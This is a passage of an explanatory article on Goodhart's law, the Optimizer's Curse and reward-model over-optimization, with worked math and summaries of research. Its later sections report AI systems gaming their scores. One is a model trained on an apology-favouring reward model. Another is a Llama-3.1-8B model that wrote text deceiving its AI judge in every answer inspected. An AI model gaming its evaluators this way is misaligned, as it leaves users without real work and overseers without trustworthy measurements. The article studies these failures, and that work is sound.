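| Standard deviation of errors (σ) | 2 | 100 |
| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Average highest estimate | 12.3 | 96 |
| The same estimate after correction | 12.0 | −2.8 |

The agent now chooses the good action. A bad action would beat it only if the bad action's original estimate reached about 770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value, which practically never happens. The corrected estimate of −2.8 is still far too high for an action worth −20, but it is low enough for the agent to choose correctly.

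In general, if the prior and the noise levels are right, the corrected estimate is the option's average true value given the evidence. Picking the option with the highest corrected estimate then gives the best result on average, and that option is on average as good as its estimate. If every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice but with a forecast closer to the prior mean.

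This is also why the correction fails if the agent doesn't know which estimates to distrust. Suppose it believes all ten estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. It then weights them all by 0.98 and still picks a bad action about 90 percent of the time. When it does, it typically expects a value above 90 and gets −20.

With only five bad actions to consider, the agent can underestimate the noise in their estimates by a factor of two and still usually avoid them. If it believes the noise is 50 when it is really 100, it picks a bad action only about 7 percent of the time, but this rises to about 79 percent if it believes the noise is 20.

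It would not be good enough for a wider search. If there were 500 bad actions and still only five good ones, an agent that believed the noise was 50 would pick a bad action almost every time, while an agent that knew the true figure would still almost never pick one. Arbital concludes more generally that searching a very large space of options will find and exploit any large flaw in the prior or in the estimates of noise.

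Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get these distributions. Companies that run many similar experiments can estimate them from data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for Meta, which tests changes to its products and tends to launch those with the highest measured benefits, in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Their method adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment, and they report that it reduces bias more than existing methods do, even when its assumptions are substantially wrong.

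Elsewhere, people have to rely on judgment. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. An AI considering a kind of plan that nobody has tried would have even less evidence, since it would have no record of how accurate such estimates had been.

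### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The errors so far were random mistakes in estimating the right quantity. A measure can also become less accurate because people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. This is Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

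For example, a regulator might require banks to hold capital reserves of 3 percent because banks with larger reserves tend to be more stable. Accountants then rearrange the balance sheets so that as much as possible counts as reserves under the regulator's definition. The reported figure rises, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of a bank's stability.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that harder optimization can enlarge errors in the goal. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all four using height, which correlates with basketball skill.

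**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect behind the Optimizer's Curse. If a measure equals the true goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who may be much shorter. Only an exact measure avoids this effect. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign variant, because the option with the highest measure is still the best bet. But that is true only if the measure is about equally reliable for all the options, as Arbital's example of ten actions shows.

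**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when very high values of the measure arise under unusual conditions, where its ordinary relationship to the goal breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example. Suppose a measure and a goal are positively correlated, but all feasible points lie inside a circle around zero. In a small sample, the point with the highest measure will usually score well on the goal too. In an enormous sample with the same correlation, that point will lie near the far edge of the circle, where the measure is at its maximum and the goal is at zero.

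**Causal Goodhart** occurs when somebody raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. The AI health coach made the same kind of mistake when it chose the shaking machine.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves other agents with their own goals. Once a team selects players by height, players have a reason to lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a story from colonial India, which they treat as possibly untrue. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

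These effects often occur together. An AI that fills space with molecular smiles increases the number of smiles without making anyone happier, which is a causal failure. It also creates a world very different from the one in which smiles were a sign of happiness, which is an extremal failure.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the Optimizer's Curse with Goodhart's law to describe what might happen to an AI with a slightly wrong goal. Goodhart's Curse is his name for the tendency of strong optimization of U, the AI's utility function, to seek out places where U exceeds V, the true values. For any outcome x, we can write the score as:

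U(x) = V(x) + e(x)

Here e(x) is the error in the score. An outcome can have a high U because it is valuable, because its error is large and positive, or both. A search for the highest U therefore favors such errors as well as value.

The errors in Smith and Winkler's examples were random, but the error in an AI's goal might be a fixed mistake in how people defined or taught the goal. The builders don't know where such mistakes are, or they would have corrected them, so to them an exceptionally high score is still evidence that the AI has found one.

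Overestimates are also more dangerous than underestimates. If U scores a good plan too low, the AI may well choose another good plan instead, but if U scores a worthless plan far too high, the AI chooses that plan. U could therefore be accurate for almost every plan and still lead to a terrible choice because of a single large overestimate.

An AI that learned people's values from familiar situations would probably score familiar outcomes fairly accurately and strange ones much less accurately. The strange outcomes would then resemble the five noisy actions in Arbital's example. They would probably also be worse on average, because if value is complex, most unfamiliar outcomes would lack something people care about. This combination is the strongest reason to expect Goodhart's Curse to produce bad choices and not just disappointment. The argument assumes that the AI doesn't know how unreliable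 its scores for strange outcomes are, since otherwise it could discount those scores.

### Why a larger search finds larger errors

The more options an AI considers, the larger the maximum error is likely to be. If errors are normally distributed, the expected maximum rises slowly, from 0.85 standard deviations for three options to about 4.9 for a million. It would rise much more if extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

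A more capable AI would also consider new kinds of options, which may matter more than considering a larger number of them. The health coach could have compared a thousand more walking programs with little harm, but adding one shaking machine changed the result completely.

Many systems use gradient search instead of comparing a list of options. They start with one option and repeatedly change it in whatever direction raises the score fastest. This still selects for errors, because a change can raise the score by increasing either the option's actual value or the error in its score.

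Suppose an AI learns how fertilizer affects crops from gardens that used no more than 5 units each. It concludes that every unit adds 10 kilograms to the crop, so its score for x units is U = 10x. But too much fertilizer harms the plants, and the true benefit is V = 10x − 0.1x². The mistake is easy to miss within the range of the data, since at 5 units the score is 50 and the true benefit is 47.5.

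| Units of fertilizer | Score (U) | True benefit (V) | Error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,500 | −750 | 2,250 |

At 5 units of fertilizer, adding a little more still helps, because about nine-tenths of the increase in the score is real. At 50 units, the true benefit peaks, and any further increase in the score is all error. The score keeps rising at the same rate, so the search continues. By 150 units, the crop is 750 kilograms smaller than it would have been with no fertilizer. The formula for the score had the same flaw throughout, and the error grew because the search moved further from the gardens that supplied the data.

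A weaker search would have done less damage. An AI that stopped at 50 units would have found the best amount by accident, and one that stopped at 10 would have improved the crop without reaching amounts where the score was badly wrong. More data could also have corrected the mistake, if it came from gardens with much more fertilizer.

An AI can cause this harm without malice. The AI in the example has no goal of ruining the crop and no information that its score has diverged from the true benefit. Arbital contrasts this kind of AI with the evil genie of folklore, who understands what a person really wants and looks for a way to grant the wish that will make them miserable. An AI could find the same loophole just by searching for very high values of U. Because the fault is in the score, inspecting the AI for hostile intentions would not reveal it.

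## When does optimizing an imperfect goal end badly, and when does it not?

Goodhart's Curse doesn't affect every imperfect goal. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that nobody had yet spelled out its exact conditions "in a convincing way", and he gave a counterexample due to Garrabrant. Suppose two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normally distributed, and someone wants to maximize one but can see only the other. Their best strategy is to pick the option where the visible quantity is highest, and they will probably get a lot of the hidden one too.

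For example, let the true value V and the error be independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the score U be their sum. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, give a formula for the average true value of the options that score exactly t:

E[V | U = t] = t · Cov(U, V) / Var(U)

Here the covariance of U and V is 1 and the variance of U is 2, so the average true value is half the score. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Both are worth less than their scores, but the higher-scoring option is still the better choice, however far the search goes.

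Yudkowsky's example of the molecular smiley faces is different. An AI that maximized true happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number. The most valuable outcome therefore scores fairly high on smiles, but the highest possible score goes to an outcome with no value. He took this asymmetry as a hint about the missing condition.

### Errors with heavy tails

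Whether optimizing an imperfect goal ends badly depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. In a normal distribution, they are very rare. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. For instance, an error twice as large might be only eight times as rare, no matter how large the first error is.

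The table compares three cases. The heavy-tailed quantity in the last two columns follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with this eightfold pattern in its tails. The other quantity is normal with variance 1.

| Score | Average true value, both normal | Average true value, heavy-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
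| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 9.59 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 19.80 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value peaks at about 1 when the score is a little above 3, then falls toward zero. An agent that chose an option scoring 20 over one scoring 4 would be making a mistake. When the true values have the heavy tail instead, almost all of an extreme score reflects true value.

Thomas and Kwa explain the difference by asking which combinations of value and error are most likely to produce a high score. If both are normally distributed, the most likely way to reach a score of 20 is a moderately large amount of each, because a very large amount of either is disproportionately rare. If only the error has a heavy tail, a huge error is far more likely than any combination that includes a lot of value. If both have the same heavy tail, an option with an extreme score is equally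 likely to be almost all value or almost all error.

Thomas and Kwa prove two general results about choosing at random from all the options that score at least t. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value V, and that V has a finite average. In the first, the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost all of it usually comes from one of them. The tail of V must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, meaning that for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Then, as t rises without limit, the average true value of the chosen options approaches the average over all options. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

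In the second result, the true value has no upper limit, and the error has a tail so light that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normally distributed errors. The average true value of the chosen options then grows without limit.

The word "catastrophic" is misleading here, as a reader objected in the discussion below Thomas and Kwa's post, because it means only that optimization achieves nothing. If the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can never lower the average true value, because a more valuable option always has at least as good a chance of reaching the required score as a less valuable one. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that the average might itself be terrible. For a chatbot, the average is how it behaved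 before the training, but for a superintelligent system that could rearrange the world, it might be a random arrangement, which would leave nobody alive.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach compatible results with a different method. They take the options with the top fraction α of scores and measure how well the score correlates with the goal within that group. They call the failure weak if the correlation falls to zero as α shrinks, so that further selection is useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, so that further selection makes things worse.

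In their simplest theorem, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of the goal and follows an exponential distribution. Once selection is strict enough, the correlation is exactly zero and the average goal stops changing. This failure is very mild: if the average error is 0.1, the goal levels off at about 0.9. When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the failure is strong. Even then, the error is assumed to be independent of the goal, so the result is no worse than an option chosen at random. "Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier, as in the table's third column.

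They also give rough rules for how selective one can safely be. With normal errors, a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 remains informative even among the top one in 50 billion options. With thick-tailed errors, selecting a group smaller than the top 14 percent may do harm, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Two measures can therefore look equally good on ordinary options but differ greatly in how much they can be optimized safely.

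### Can a KL penalty prevent the failure?

In RLHF, developers usually don't maximize the reward model's score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving the language model far from its starting point:

average score − β · KL divergence

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, in the hope that the reward model is accurate there. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is a model that exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

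The proof works by making extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose the original scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, so that only about one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If training raises this share to 1 percent, the average score goes up by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead makes one answer in a thousand score above 10,000, the average again goes up by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. Using rarer and more extreme answers produces the same gain with even less KL divergence. If the scores were normal with a variance of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

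This result does not assume that error and value are independent. It applies to language models because they build a text one piece at a time and receive a score that depends only on the finished text. If the true value of the original model's answers is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence also keeps the average true value close to where it started, even as the score can rise without limit.

The penalty works if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. As developers relax the penalty, the average true value achieved by the best model under it grows without limit.

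Kwa and colleagues note that the harmful models are only one family of high-scoring models, and that training might not produce them. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case the model could really improve. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Training can then raise the score by making the model's rare, vastly overrated answers even more extreme, while staying at the target by making its ordinary answers somewhat worse.

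They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words and word pieces) with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

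Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for sequences that Starling would overrate. A chatbot that produced the best one they found 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy tails would instead allow a large gain at a small divergence. The result is reassuring for these two reward models, but there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might find worse ones. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues think exceptions would be unusual.

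Developers could remove heavy tails by setting maximum and minimum scores, but this can create a new error if the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, an AI that trades stocks would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both received the minimum score.

Another approach is to penalize a different measure of distance. A later comment on Thomas and Kwa's post describes a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the probabilities. In the example above, raising the share of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 90,000. If developers limit the chi-squared divergence, and the score has some minimum correlation with the true reward, the gap between the score and the true reward is bounded. The limit also prevents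 the new model from doing anything that the original model would almost never do, so this approach is most useful when the original model is already capable.

### When the error depends on the outcome

If error and value were independent, the light-tailed errors should have made optimization safe. But in earlier experiments, answers eventually got worse as a language model was trained harder on a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent. Training for high error may bring out features of an answer that people actively dislike.

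A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post makes the same objection more generally, arguing that people usually worry about a proxy because it behaves differently in different kinds of situations. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhuman manipulation, and the resulting error would not resemble random noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the theorems about independent errors model regressional Goodhart, whereas this is extremal Goodhart. A reply on behalf of the post agrees that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

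Errors can depend on true value in ways that look harmless. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. The score is unbiased at every level of value, all the errors are light-tailed, and the best options are scored perfectly. Yet strong optimization fails. An option that scores 6 is either worth exactly 6 or mediocre with a large error, and the mediocre kind is about 300,000 times as common.

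As the required score rises, the average true value of the chosen options therefore stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1. If every option had the same error variance of 4, the average would grow without limit. In this example, making the score more accurate for the best options stopped that growth, because those options no longer received the upward errors they needed to score as high as the others.

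The outcome can also be much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is lower. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and as selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit. Thomas and Kwa expect some dependence of this kind between the error and the goal in practice, because complicated plans have larger effects on the world and are also harder to judge. Dependence can also help. Mathematical proofs in a formal language are easy to check, so a very good answer there might be less likely to have a large error than a bad one.

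Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and added a benign case to the weak and strong ones. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and the outlook worsens as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. The summary also notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

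### How small an error can be catastrophic?

Developers cannot observe the tails of an error they don't know about, but they can test how often a system's judgments agree with people's. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a test could guarantee. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its score U passes a test of similarity to the human values V. The agent then optimizes the world for U.

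They define an optimizer by how it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. It starts with some probability for every state and has a power k. When k = 0, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising k never lowers the average of U. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where U is close to its maximum, and the average of U approaches that maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimizer multiplies the probability of each state by e^(kU), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

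A score is catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, eventually drives the average human value down to its lowest level. It is η-catastrophic if the average ends up at η or below, where η is a chosen level below the best that people could have. A score that does harm with some optimizers but not others meets neither definition.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and U and V both rate each one between 0 and 1. The test requires U and V to differ in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 assumes that people don't rate all states equally and rate none of them at 1. A catastrophic score can then pass the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is just enough to allow a single mistake. For example, the agent might agree with people about every state except the worst one, which it rates at 1.

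Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

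The agent rates three of the four states correctly, so it passes any test that allows a quarter of its ratings to be wrong. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all four states equally likely gives an average human value of 0.5. This average falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. With ten switches, the test would have to rule out even one mistake among 1,024 combinations.

Theorem 4.2 gives a more hopeful result for worlds in which people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings in total. The more perfect states there are, the more errors a catastrophic score must contain. It must rate a worst state too high and also be wrong about every perfect state, since otherwise an optimizer could settle on a perfect state that the agent also rates at 1. If people gave both trains going straight a rating of 1, a catastrophic score would have to get at least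 two of the four ratings wrong. In a world with a million states, 10,000 of them perfect, it would have to get at least 10,001 wrong.

The result is worse in the continuous version, where a state of the world is a point with n coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and U and V are continuous functions that reach both 0 and 1. The researchers sample states from a probability density and require the chance that U and V differ by more than α to be less than β. Theorem 5.1 proves that for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic score passes this test. The proof adds a thin spike to V at the worst point, so that the agent rates this point at 1. A random test almost never hits the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimizer always finds it. If the researchers tested the single worst point directly, no fully catastrophic score could pass, but scores that lead to states almost as bad still could.

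The third version returns to the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the agent now cares about everything people care about, though it may weigh those things differently. U and V are both continuous and increase with every attribute, and only a bounded set of combinations is feasible. The agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. By Theorem 6.1, some score of this kind leaves people at η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to them.

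One of the paper's examples is a restaurant agent whose goal includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, the plan it ranks highest could be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Including every attribute in the agent's goal still limits the damage. In the earlier example, people value x + 2y, where x² + y² ≤ 100, and the best state is worth 22.4. If neither quantity can be negative, the worst state on the frontier has 10 of x and no y, so people never end up with a value below 10, whatever weights the agent uses. There is no such guarantee if the agent ignores an attribute. Cross and colleagues note that total catastrophe is possible only if the feasible region has an unusual shape.

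### Is failure the likely result?

All these theorems concern whether a catastrophic score exists. Cross and colleagues accept that a thin spike at the worst possible state is a strange thing for a system to learn, and they expect the most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible score, which their model leaves out. They suggest that training might favor simple scores, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the scores, and nobody knows the right language for a trained network. The results therefore show that random testing cannot rule out catastrophe, but not that a system that passes the tests will probably be catastrophic.

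*Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the stronger claim that strong failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. It argues that optimization stays useful only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely when the error can grow in any of the many directions the score doesn't constrain. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure these tails or find in advance the point where optimization stops being useful. The paper therefore calls for limiting optimization, for example by ending training early or restricting a model's capacity.

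The part about ignorance is convincing, but it does not support the word "default", because not knowing the tails gives no reason to think they are bad. The claim that the error has many ways to grow is a better reason, though it is a judgment about complicated systems rather than a theorem. Measurements of Pythia and Starling give some evidence against heavy tails, but reward models fail despite those light tails, which suggests that dependence is the more serious danger. A limit could still be wise even if strong failure were only possible, but a safety margin is hard to set when nobody knows where the danger begins.

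Similarly, the complexity of value does not by itself establish its fragility. Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He expects that if someone wrote an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and then began altering it, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this claim and finds that extremal Goodhart comes closest. If two sets of values agree only within a limited range of options, the best option by one standard in a vastly larger space may be no better than a random option by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless to people.

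Carlsmith points out that this argument is not conclusive without an explanation of when or why the correlation breaks down. Yudkowsky's best-known examples also involve particular kinds of small difference, as Katja Grace has noted. They remove something very specific, such as boredom, without which the future might repeat one perfect experience forever.

Carlsmith tests the argument mainly by applying it to people. Human values also differ, and moral systems that agree about theft and charity recommend very different futures when taken to extremes. If every small difference in values led to disaster, each person would have to regard a future built on anyone else's ideals as nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than one full of paperclips. If that is right, either people's values would become more similar after reflection, or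 values are less fragile than the general argument implies.

A comment on Arbital suggests a possible reason. Two friends may have learned much the same concepts, such as happiness and friendship, but give them different weights. An AI that optimized the wrong friend's values would then do less harm than one whose concept of happiness also includes things that aren't happy. This fits the results about attributes, where wrong weights usually do less harm than missing attributes. The explanation is speculative, but it would mean the danger depends on what kind of error a system has.

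The fragility claim also applies only to extreme optimization. It is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to gain the power to reshape the world, or to use that power to pursue a single score. The conditions below matter most for an AI that does both, but several also apply to ordinary training.

| | Favors harm | Favors safety |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme errors | More common than extreme true values | Much rarer than extreme true values |
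| Where large errors occur | Mostly among bad or mediocre options | About equally at every level of value, or mostly among good options |
| What the score covers | It omits something valuable that competes for resources | It includes everything people value, with roughly the right weights |
| Options within reach | Many are unlike anything people have checked | Nearly all resemble options people have checked |
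| Strength of optimization | It continues after the true value has peaked | It stops while the true value is still rising |
| Outcomes people would accept | Very few | Many |
| A typical outcome | Terrible, so a useless score is dangerous | Tolerable, so a useless score mostly wastes effort |

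## Do today's AI systems exploit errors in their goals?

AI systems exploit errors in the scores that developers use to train and test them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training learned to apologize and kept doing it, and the training run collapsed.

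Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an AI system exploits errors in its goal, and "over-optimization" when the system's score keeps rising but the quality of its work falls. To detect over-optimization, they need a measure of quality separate from the score. Human judgments are the obvious choice, but collecting many of them is expensive.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The first careful measurements date from 2022, when language models were much weaker than they are now. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense of human judgments by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.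 They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to produce higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score R for each method, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

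best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A score of zero is the original model's average. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how much errors in the proxy lower it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
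| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gold score peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's average answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using no more than 1,000 answers, so the larger experiment tested the formula beyond the range used to choose it, and they report that their formulas predict accurately.

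The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero only at d ≈ 7.4.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers increasingly unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not have made the gold score fall.

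Both formulas fall without limit as d grows, but this doesn't show that real failures would worsen without limit. The experiments covered a limited range, and a curve that fits well there may not fit elsewhere. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating because more capable systems might deliberately manipulate the proxy and break the pattern.

Gold scores rose higher before declining when the proxy was larger or was trained on more data. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. When the researchers replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

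Another remedy is to collect new judgments during training and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

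The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of people. The gold model and the proxies were versions of the same language model, GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that people would notice. The experiments also leave out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers they really want.

### Newer reward models and judges

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimizes less than one with 1 billion under such methods, so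 exploitation doesn't always get worse as models grow.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the number of answers, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score.

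This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theoretical model sets a matching limit:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), optimizing harder cannot raise the limit, because the data don't contain enough information about which answers are better. More data raises the limit slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41 percent.

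For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits the results almost as well as the exact formula, so the diminishing returns are better established than that formula. The trend held when random noise changed about a third of the gold model's verdicts. But Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences, and they only selected among answers from an unchanged language model, so they did not test whether the law holds when the model itself is trained.

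Developers also use language models as AI judges to grade other models' answers. Some judges follow a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained with rubrics on medical questions and tested on a different set. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps, then fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the training score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak over the same period.

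The damage was greater in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Yet its answers looked more professional, because they were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

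A better judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its grades. They then trained three language models to get high grades from the smaller judges.

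Most of the language models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually received the top grade of 9 from their judge, but their gold grades collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed gold grades to peak higher, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold grades kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of the trained models, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that deceived the judge into giving it a high grade. It did this in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn about the deception, but the judge still gave high grades. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The small model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons there and ranked above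 Gemini 2.5, a far more capable system.

In any experiment with a gold model, a gold score that falls while the training score rises shows that the training score has stopped tracking the gold standard. If both scores rise, the answers may be improving, or the AI may have learned to exploit an error that both scores share, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

Testing the judges beforehand gave little warning of how training with them would turn out. A judge that didn't reason but had rubrics from the gold judge scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, while the smaller of the two reasoning judges scored only 85.9. Yet training with the first judge led to a visible collapse in the gold grades, and training with the second did not. The test measured agreement on ordinary answers, so it couldn't show how either judge would respond to the unusual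 answers that training produced.

### Training that did no harm

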